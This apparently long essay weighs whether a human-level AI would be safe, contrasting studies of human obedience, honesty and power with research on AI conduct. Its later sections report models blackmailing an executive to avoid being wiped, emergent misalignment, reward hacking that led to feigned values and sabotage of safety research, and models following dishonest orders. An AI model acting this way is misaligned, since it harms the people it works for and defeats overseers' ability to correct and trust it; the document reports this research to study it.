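Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which had millions of subjects. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had tens of thousands of soldiers camped nearby. These conquests are worrying precedents for a human-level AI because, as far as anyone can tell, the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Pizarro couldn't read, though Cortés was a gifted schemer with some legal training.

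Cortés and Pizarro had steel, horses and guns, but these did not stop the Aztecs from driving Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killing hundreds of his men. He came back with tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, may have caused the war by killing their father.

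Intelligence helped Cortés conquer the Aztecs. With the help of his interpreter Malintzin, he realised how many of their neighbours and subjects hated them, and he exploited that hatred well. But he couldn't have planned the smallpox, and he might well have lost without it. Another conquistador, Pánfilo de Narváez, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Anyone who studies only Cortés and Pizarro will overestimate how often a few hundred people can conquer an empire.

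In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, its own laboratories, and university-trained chemists and biologists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill people in very large numbers. The sect tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. Its nerve gas attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and fourteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, where thousands more were injured. These were far fewer deaths than the sect had hoped for. A man with no scientific training killed more people, 86, when he drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016.

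Aum's scientists had learned their subjects at university, but they had never made weapons. They worked in secret, so they couldn't ask anyone who had. They were probably also reluctant to tell Asahara that something wasn't working, and they made the gas for the subway in a hurry because they expected a police raid. A human-level AI might also struggle to make weapons if it had read every textbook but never worked in a laboratory.

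Three cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to find the phrase "human-level" reassuring. People of ordinary intelligence have destroyed empires when they had allies and luck. Aum was clever and had terrible intentions, but it did less harm than either conquistador.

### One mind and a society

Grace thinks people make a similar mistake when they credit humanity's success to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he has inherited the discoveries made since her time and can trade with millions of strangers. Grace argues that we shouldn't expect an AI with only the intelligence of one human to achieve much more than Alice did.

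Unlike someone in the Stone Age, an AI can read what people have written, and Grace guesses that AIs will be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. But Bob's power also depends on what other people let him do. He can earn a salary, sign a contract and vote. An AI may have none of these rights, and if its owner keeps whatever it earns, it won't get rich by working hard.

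Even an AI somewhat cleverer than a person could not invent technology that is beyond a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace notes that having John von Neumann on the project did not make the work quick.

This is a good argument about one copy of a model, but a much weaker one about all the copies together, because they could form the organisation themselves. Grace allows that a large group of AIs might together be more capable than a large number of people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that AIs able to copy themselves could come to far outnumber humans. By the earlier estimate, the computing power used to train a leading model in 2026 could run about 1.6 million copies for a year, or sixteen for every person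 who worked on the Manhattan Project.

However, a million copies of an AI answering separate users' questions would need a common purpose, a way to communicate and someone to divide up the work before they could act as an organisation. They would also need equipment. Most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran the enormous plants that produced uranium and plutonium, which no number of copies could have done from a data centre.

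### Minds without hands

In *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, bases his case against fears of extinction partly on this gap between intelligence and physical power. According to Georgia Tech's summary, he argues that an AI could escape human control only if it had its own power supply, the means to maintain itself, and something like robots to act for it. A data centre depends on people for all of these. Mueller adds that physical laws limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute.

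He is right that a mind in a data centre can't hit anyone, and this makes a single copy of an AI safer than a person for most of the offences in the Swedish study. He is also probably right that today's AIs could not survive long without human help, but an AI could do a great deal of harm while people still kept its servers running.

Powerful people seldom do the physical work themselves. Asahara persuaded five of his followers to carry the nerve gas onto the subway for him. An AI that can pay, persuade or deceive people can likewise get them to act for it, so its lack of a body protects us only as far as people refuse to do what it asks. Fraud and attacks on computers don't require a body.

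Mueller also argues that when an AI seems to disobey, the fault lies in its instructions and programmers can correct it. His example is a boat-racing game in which an AI scored more points by circling than by finishing the race. Dung appears to use the same game to show that a system can be very skilful at something pointless. Mueller is reassured that the programmers could fix the problem, but they could do so because they saw the boat circling and the AI had no way to stop them. A fault that appeared once in a million tasks, or only when nobody was watching, would be much harder to correct.

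He also argues that AI is not a single thing, and that different laws and institutions govern its different uses. In medicine, for example, regulators and doctors can oversee it. This bears on opportunity, because a copy that reads X-rays might have no access to a bank, even if another copy of the same model did.

### What people assume about clever machines

Most people seem to assume, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, that more intelligent agents are more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies (they published their plans before collecting the data) with 3,895 participants, mainly in Britain. In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, and were told that experts had found the agent's intelligence to be either extremely high or very low. People rated the agent as more moral when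 its intelligence was high, whether it was the man or the machine.

In another study's scenarios, Tom took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent, and OmegaAI became more intelligent through a breakthrough in machine learning. Nothing else about them changed, but participants rated both as more moral than before, and the increase was larger for OmegaAI.

Participants may only have meant that a more intelligent machine would know more about morality, which would be reasonable, so Myers and Everett told later participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals. They also asked separately about moral understanding, which they call moral competence, and moral motivation. When Tom or OmegaAI became more intelligent, ratings of moral understanding rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of moral motivation rose less, by about half a standard deviation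 for Tom and a whole one for OmegaAI. People expected a machine that had become better at achieving its goals to care more about fairness and helping others.

They also trusted the cleverer machine more, but their views on danger were less consistent. Greater intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in some studies, less dangerous in two others, and made no clear difference in two more. In the last study, 365 people said directly what effect they expected greater intelligence to have, and on average they thought it would make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a clever machine as more able to do harm but less willing to, and that these two impressions partly cancel out.

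These studies measure how people judge danger, not how great the danger is. Participants read a short description of an imaginary machine and had no evidence about how a real one behaves. Similarly, a survey finding that most people think flying is riskier than driving would not show that it is.

The participants may be roughly right about current systems. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this mainly to developers' work to make them behave well. If people believe that intelligence alone makes models behave well, they may see less reason to fund that work.

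The same habit could lead people to assume that a human-level AI with human-level moral understanding also cares about right and wrong.

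## How people behave with power, under orders and when unobserved

The argument that a human-level AI would be safe relies on how safely people behave, so it matters what people do when the usual restraints weaken. Psychologists and economists have studied this with experiments in which people could profit from cheating, or somebody in charge told them to hurt a stranger. These experiments are a better guide than criminal records, which mostly describe people who had little power and some fear of getting caught.

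### Lost wallets and private dice

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested ordinary honesty with 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant handed in each wallet at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or public office, claimed to have found it in the street, and hurried off without leaving a name. Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a shopping list and business cards showing the owner's email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45.

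Staff contacted the owners of about 51% of the wallets with money in them, compared with 40% of those without, so their honesty wasn't limited to cases where it cost them little. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Reporting there rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Fear of being caught doesn't seem to explain this, since security cameras and onlookers made no meaningful difference to the pattern. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there, so staff weren't keeping the cash and returning the wallets.

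The team asked 299 people to predict the American results. On average, these people guessed that staff would report 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of those with the most money. A sample of 279 leading economists made better predictions, but they also failed to foresee that staff would report wallets with more money more often.

Cohn and colleagues think two motives outweighed the money. One was concern for the owner, since staff were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which is useless to anyone else. The other was reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In a separate survey, people said that keeping $94 would feel more like stealing than keeping $13, so this reluctance grew along with the temptation. That gives some hope that an ordinary conscience would hold up when the stakes rise, although $94 is not a large sum.

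Ordinary behavior also varies widely by country. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%, and differences in wealth explained little of that. A hotel clerk who puts a wallet in a drawer and forgets it has done nothing very wrong, but counts in the study the same as one who spends the money.

Laboratory games remove the effort of writing an email. In a typical one, a participant rolls a die where nobody else can see it, says what came up, and receives a dollar for each pip. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but researchers can tell how much a group has lied, because honest rolls average 3.5. They score the group as

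(average claim − 3.5) ÷ (6 − 3.5)

which is 0 if everyone is honest and 1 if everyone claims a six. An average claim of 4.25 gives 0.3. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying.

*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments of this kind and found a similar score for dice, about 30%. It also estimated that about half of people lied at all in dice games, in games where one player can mislead another about money, and in number puzzles that people mark themselves. In coin-flip games, the estimate was about 30%. If heads wins a prize and 65 out of 100 people report heads, about 15 of the roughly 50 who tossed tails are lying, or 30%. People lied less outside the laboratory (26%) than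 inside it (49%), partly because researchers used different games in the two settings.

These averages are less reliable than they look. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, found that the coin-flip figure included one set of studies 48 times. The prize in those studies was a Lindt chocolate, which many participants may not have wanted enough to lie for. Counting the set once would raise the rate from 30% to 35%. At the other extreme, the collection included a few small samples coded as 100% liars on very thin evidence. Gerlach and colleagues corrected two errors and still got 30% for coins and 50% for dice, but accepted that such an average depends on which experiments people happened to run.

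Even allowing for the criticism, many people stay honest when lying is safe and profitable, and most of those who cheat take less than they could. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reports that some people refuse even €150 for a single lie. It also describes how easily people find excuses for lying. When participants rolled the die three times but had to report only the first roll, they lied more, apparently because reporting a higher number they had actually rolled felt less like making one up. Gächter and Schulz used this version to compare countries in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*. In countries where rule-breaking is common, participants' claims looked much as they would if everyone had reported their best roll. People also lie more when the lie helps someone else or when they need a partner to tell it with them.

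Shalvi and colleagues warn that most of this research looks at people who decide alone and needn't fear being caught or punished. An AI working for a company would have colleagues, instructions and an employer who benefits if it lies, and the little we know suggests that people behave less honestly in those conditions.

### Milgram's switches

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, studied obedience to instructions in the early 1960s. He advertised for men to take part in what he called a memory experiment. Each volunteer played the teacher and was told to give the learner in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. In one of the best-known versions, he complained, screamed and demanded to be let out, and finally fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him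 to continue. The most forceful thing the experimenter said was that the teacher had no other choice.

In that version, 25 of 40 men (62.5%) went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who had read the plan expected about one person in a thousand to do so. But Milgram ran more than twenty versions, and obedience varied widely between them.

| What Milgram changed | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
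| Learner in the next room, complaining aloud | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Teacher chooses every shock himself | 2.5% |

When teachers could choose the shock level, 38 out of 40 never went beyond the learner's first loud protest. Few of the men wanted to hurt anyone, yet most did so under orders. The men who saw two others refuse show that a dissenter makes it easier for the people around him to stop. This matters for the comparison with AI because, if all the teachers were copies of one character, there would probably be a dissenter in every group or in none.

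Ethics committees no longer allow the full experiment, so in 2009 Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's study, 33 of 40 men continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 went to the end. Burger told his participants three times that they could leave and keep their money. Even so, 28 of 40 men and women were ready to continue (70%, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's study). FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2025 replication by Grzyb and colleagues, which found obedience close to Milgram's levels. Neither the location nor the framing of the task made a significant difference.

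The more serious dispute is about whether Milgram's volunteers thought the shocks were real. If they saw through the trick, they were only humouring a scientist. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations, the people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. In recordings of 91 conversations from immediately after the sessions, most of the obedient subjects justified going on by saying they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

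But a man who had just ignored someone's screams had a reason to say he never believed in them. Doubts could have caused the obedience, or obedience could have caused people to claim doubts afterwards, and Murata's figures fit both explanations. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue in *True believers* that disbelief can't easily explain how people behaved in the experiments and their many replications, and fits badly with what participants said. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, nearly half of those who obeyed to the end said they had fully believed in the shocks. Counting only them as obedient would lower the obedience rate from 62.5% to about 30%, which is still a large share of ordinary men.

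In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King used a puppy as the victim instead of a person, so nobody could have thought the victim was acting. They told 26 students to give the puppy real shocks, which it visibly felt, and 20 of them continued to the highest level.

Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. *Rethinking the Classic ‘Obedience’ Studies* (Pacific Standard) describes the theory of "engaged followership", that people do harm because they identify with a cause, in this case science. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports an analysis of the interviews that found little support for this theory. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes recordings in which the supposedly obedient subjects broke the rules of the study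 most of the time. They kept pressing the switches but didn't do the job faithfully, which is hard to reconcile with either blind obedience or devotion to science.

For a human-level AI, the exact motive for obeying may matter less than the obedience itself. Developers train models to follow instructions. If a model were as obedient as Milgram's volunteers, how dangerous it was would depend a great deal on who gave the orders.

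### Control over other people's money

Milgram's teachers could hurt the learner, but the experimenter was in charge. Economists study what people do when they are in charge themselves with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of more than 20,000 decisions found that dictators gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing and 17% split the money equally. However, this generosity depends on the options available. John List found in 2007 that far fewer people gave anything when they could also take some of the stranger's money.

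*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) varied how much power leaders had. Leaders decided what they and their followers would earn, and could choose options that paid themselves more but left the group as a whole poorer. Among 478 participants, leaders chose such options more often when they had more followers and when they had more ways to divide the money. In a second experiment with 240 participants, people who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having power over time. Powerful leaders with high testosterone behaved worst, but this result needs to be repeated in larger samples before anyone relies on it.

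Other research on power has not replicated well. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to recall having power over someone, then told all the students to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had thought about power were more likely to draw an E that looked backwards to everyone else, as if power had made them forget other people's point of view. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated this at about twenty universities and found no effect. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed their hormones and made them take more risks, but a 2015 repeat with 200 people found only that people said they felt more powerful.

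One reason to trust the payoff games more than the failed experiments is that Bendahan and colleagues gave people some power, if only a little, while the failed experiments asked people to remember power or act it out. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners, is weak evidence of what power does to people who haven't been coached. Thibault Le Texier found in its archives that the experimenters had told the guards what sort of behaviour they wanted.

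Diplomats in New York provided a better test by accident. Until late 2002, immunity let them ignore parking fines, and they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel compared diplomats by country and found that Swedes and Norwegians had no unpaid tickets, while Kuwaitis averaged nearly 250 each per year. Since all of them had the same immunity, the difference must have come largely from habits and values they brought with them. When the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98%.

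### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In July 1942 a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen was stationed in occupied Poland. Most came from Hamburg, and many were working-class men of around forty, too old to be useful to the army. Near the village of Józefów their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He was visibly upset and offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. By evening the battalion had killed about 1,500 people.

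Over the next sixteen months the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced at least 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, about 166 deaths for every man in the unit. Hardly any of the men had done anything in civilian life to suggest they would become killers.

For *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning used statements the men gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. He estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the shootings refused or found ways to avoid them. A smaller group was eager, and the rest did as they were told. After the war, defence lawyers could not produce a single case of a German who was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians, so fear of execution does not explain why the men obeyed. Browning gives more weight to pressure from comrades. A man who refused left his friends to do a horrible job and looked weak in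 front of them. Browning also cites deference to authority, careerism, propaganda and the hardening effect of repetition. He draws on Milgram but notes that the policemen, unlike Milgram's volunteers, knew exactly what they were doing to their victims.

Daniel Goldhagen read much of the same evidence for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached a different conclusion. He argues that the men killed because they shared a hatred of Jews so deep that they thought killing them was right. In his view, men acting only under pressure would not have added needless cruelty or posed for photographs with their victims. He also describes Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann, a company commander in the battalion, who refused to sign a declaration that his men would not steal from Poles. Hoffmann thought the demand insulted his men's honour. He was able to disobey an order on moral grounds, but he did not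 disobey the order to commit mass murder.

Browning replied that the battalion also killed Poles, whom Goldhagen's theory doesn't cover, and that the battalion's fourteen men from Luxembourg seem to have behaved much like the Germans although they had grown up in a different political culture. Most historians have found the theory's single cause too simple. Both accounts rest on what suspects told prosecutors twenty years later, when admitting to hatred would have been legally dangerous, so the records probably understate their hatred.

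The two explanations suggest different dangers in an AI with an ordinary character. If Browning is right, the policemen's moral understanding was mostly intact, but group pressure overcame their moral motivation. An AI like them might know that its orders were wrong and still carry them out. If Goldhagen is right, their moral understanding was corrupt, and an AI that had learned right and wrong from their society would have carried out the same orders without pressure.

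### The violent few

In peacetime, by contrast, a small minority commits most of the violence. At the 2024 homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people a year, roughly one person in 270 would die by homicide over a 73-year life, and killers would probably be no more common than victims. In the Swedish registers, the 1% of people with three or more violent convictions had about 170 times as many violent convictions per person as everyone else.

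Psychopathy is rare too, though estimates vary with the test. A 2021 meta-analysis by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues, covering 11,497 adults, estimated that 4.5% of the general population has it. The estimate fell to 1.2% when they included only studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which clinicians usually treat as the standard. Questionnaires tend to give higher figures because they also pick up people with milder traits. At the lower rate, a developer who copied a randomly chosen adult would have about a 1 in 80 chance of copying a psychopath.

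Psychopaths and the violent 1% aren't the same group. Many psychopaths never commit a violent crime, and most violent prisoners aren't psychopaths. But both figures support the optimist's belief that a typical person is safe to have as a neighbour.

At least eight in ten of the men in the battalion who were assigned to kill did so. Screening recruits for psychopathy or criminal records would have removed very few of them.

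People who stand to gain a great deal of power can be dangerous even without orders. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800, and found that about 15% were murdered. Their murder rate was roughly 1,000 per 100,000 years of rule, which is almost 200 times today's world homicide rate and far above the rate in medieval Europe as a whole. The killers were often rivals with something to gain and were hardly average people, since most courtiers who could have poisoned a king never tried.

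This evidence suggests that most people behave decently among rough equals under laws that work, and it shows that orders, excuses and loyal companions can quickly weaken that decency. It is much weaker evidence of how an average person would behave with great power. The fullest wallet held $94, Milgram's teachers controlled one switchboard for less than an hour, and Bendahan's leaders set the pay of a handful of strangers. No experiment has given an ordinary adult a million obedient assistants or a permanent escape from punishment. Hereditary monarchy came closest, since it gave kingdoms to people by birth, but those people had grown up expecting to rule, among relatives who might want them dead.

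## Tests of AI moral judgment and conduct against people

Researchers can give an AI many of the tests they have used on people. In some, the AI only has to say what is right, and in others it gets a chance to do something wrong. AI models do very well when asked for their moral opinion, but they are much less consistent when cheating would help them finish a task.

### Moral advice from a machine

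In 2024 the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues put the same ethical questions to GPT-4 and to a group of university students. They showed the answers in pairs to a representative sample of 299 American adults, who didn't know that a machine had written any of them. The adults rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, more intelligent and more trustworthy than the students'. When they were then told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict. Aharoni and his colleagues suspected that people recognized GPT-4's answers because they were better reasoned than the students'.

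In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

Judged by ordinary adults, AI reached an ordinary adult's level of moral understanding some time ago. But the judges saw only the finished text, and people can mistake fluent writing for good judgement. Appiah also writes for newspaper readers, who want to enjoy the column as well as learn from it.

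Other tests have found biases in the models' moral judgement. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when breaking a moral rule would have produced a better result, they had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. In a second experiment, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", while people weren't. If a nurse asked a model with this bias whether she should report a colleague's mistake, and later asked whether she should keep quiet about it, the model might answer no both times and so give her opposite advice.

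Cheung and her colleagues traced both biases to the last stage of training, in which developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot. A preference for inaction would make a powerful AI reluctant to seize control for the greater good, but also slower to step in when somebody else was doing harm. The biases appeared in answers to questions, which may be a poor guide to what the same model does when it is working on a task.

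A model may give a sensible moral answer by reproducing reasoning from its training text, without doing any reasoning of its own. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, writing in *Nature* in 2026, call this the facsimile problem. They suggest testing models on cases that are unlikely to appear in that text and that superficially resemble a different kind of case. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A thoughtful adviser might ask how the child will feel about a grandfather who is also a biological father, while a model that only matches patterns might warn about incest. The article proposes these tests, so it doesn't show how much today's models imitate. People also get most of their moral opinions from others, and an ordinary adult might struggle with the same case.

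### The same orders for people and machines

A chatbot left to itself can seem kinder than the average person. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's choices in the dictator game and several similar games with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. Where GPT-4 differed from the average person, it was usually more generous and more cooperative. It played roughly as if the other player's winnings mattered as much as its own. But a chatbot has nothing to spend money on, so it gave up nothing by being generous, whereas a person who shares ten dollars has ten dollars less to spend.

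Most AI agents work for somebody, and the greater risk is that they will do whatever that person wants, so an AI's own greed may be the wrong thing to test. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this risk in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using the die-roll game and paying one cent for each pip. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent, sometimes a human and sometimes an AI, who would report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus by following their instructions.

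Almost all the agents, human and machine, obeyed instructions to be honest. Humans and machines differed when told to cheat as much as possible. The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and owed the Red Cross 35% of whatever they declared. A summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, published under the same title, gives the share of agents who carried out fully dishonest instructions.

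| Task | People who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests in the die-roll game, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. Differences in wording didn't explain the gap between the models and people. When the researchers gave each group the instructions meant for the other, the models still cheated and many of the people still refused, although refusing lost them the bonus.

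About 15% of the people who wrote instructions for the die-roll game said they wanted their agent to cheat as much as possible, which is about 150 in every thousand. Human agents would have carried out about 63 of those 150 instructions, and GPT-4 about 140. The number of maximal cheats would more than double, even though no more people wanted to cheat, because GPT-4 complies more often.

AI agents can also make their owners less honest. In a separate part of the study, 95% of people reported their rolls truthfully when they did it themselves. When they could instead set a machine's dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from a lie without telling or requesting one. People who could pick an agent by its record preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely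 dishonest person. A company that sells AI agents might therefore lose customers if it made its agents more honest.

Köbis and his colleagues tried to stop the cheating by adding reminders. A general message about fairness and integrity helped somewhat, but a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. The reminders reduced cheating most in GPT-4, the oldest model, and less in the newer ones. Presumably all of the models could have explained that inventing a die roll is dishonest, so the prohibition probably worked because it was an order, not because it gave them new information.

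This is the closest we have to a fair comparison, and the people were clearly safer. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have changed how they train models a great deal since. The stakes were only a few cents. The human agents could also refuse easily, because their orders came in writing from a stranger. Milgram's volunteers refused far more often when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone than when he was in the room. A person whose boss is standing at her desk might obey at a rate much closer to GPT-4's.

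### Blackmail at a fictional company

AI models have also misbehaved when nobody asked them to. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several other models did so in about 80%. Telling the models not to use people's private lives as leverage made blackmail much rarer but didn't end it.

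Some of the models described blackmail as unethical in their written reasoning and then sent the threat. An adult who did this would have the moral understanding the premise requires, but her motivation to act on it would have failed under pressure.

Lynch and his colleagues didn't put any people in the model's position, so there is no human figure to compare with their 96% blackmail rate. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange. Being wiped might be most like being killed, and most of us would forgive someone who resorted to blackmail to save her own life. But if it is more like being fired, blackmail looks much worse. Experimenters also can't credibly threaten volunteers with either. The scenario left the model few other ways to survive, and people also behave badly when they have few options.

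Anthropic later investigated why its models had done this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations, so it hadn't covered what to do when the model was working alone with access to email. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories, many of which are science fiction about machines turning on people. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

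That last detail shows one of the stranger differences between an AI's character and a person's. A nurse doesn't become less honest when someone calls her by the wrong name. Some of Claude's good behaviour seems to have depended on a role that the model didn't always treat as its own.

### How far a lesson spreads

An AI's character can also change more suddenly than a person's. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the programmer hadn't mentioned to the user. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also began to produce malicious advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were of this sort, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

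The same training had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class. Without such requests, the model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would secretly sabotage a stranger's program, and then behaved like that character elsewhere.

An AI's virtues seem to be more closely linked than a person's, so a mistake in one part of its training can make it behave badly in other areas, as can every copy of it. People who get used to doing one bad thing may also find others easier, as Browning thought the policemen of Battalion 101 did. But a programmer who spends a month hiding flaws in software for a dishonest employer will probably still give her neighbour sensible advice about his marriage, and we would not expect her to start advocating human slavery.

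The damage can also be easier to undo in a model than in a person. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

Betley's models learned from examples chosen to be bad, which a careful developer could leave out. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that the same thing can happen by accident. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks of the kind the company uses in real training, by writing programs that passed the automatic check without solving the problem. The model also began to feign good values and sabotage safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it cheated just as much but mostly behaved well elsewhere. As with the insecure code, the wider misbehavior apparently depended on whether the model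 was learning to break rules or to do something permitted.

Good training might generalize as easily as bad training does. Kutasov and colleagues tried various ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct and measured the results in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Runs with misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
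| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people on moral dilemmas | about 1% |

Thousands of demonstrations of good conduct hardly helped by themselves, but adding the reasons for that conduct helped a great deal. The advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much text about temptations, even though the dilemma was always the user's. They also improved the model's behaviour in a wider set of tests. In other experiments, training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

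Practising directly for the test improved behaviour much less than the scores suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had practised on made-up scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this practice. A perfect score can therefore mean that a model has learned to be good or only that it has learned to recognise the test.

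In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was more pessimistic in general. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't flatly contradict Kutasov's team, because they found methods that generalize more widely than the obvious ones, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Kutasov's team also admit that even Opus 4.5 gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", and they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

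People's honesty also varies with the situation. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal, and found that a child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another. An AI whose good behaviour depends on the context is somewhat like people in this respect. But we have a long record of the contexts in which people behave badly, and only a few years of such records for AI.

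### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, began publishing its tests of leading models in the Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. One test counts how often an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to write a program might write one that works only on the examiner's questions. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

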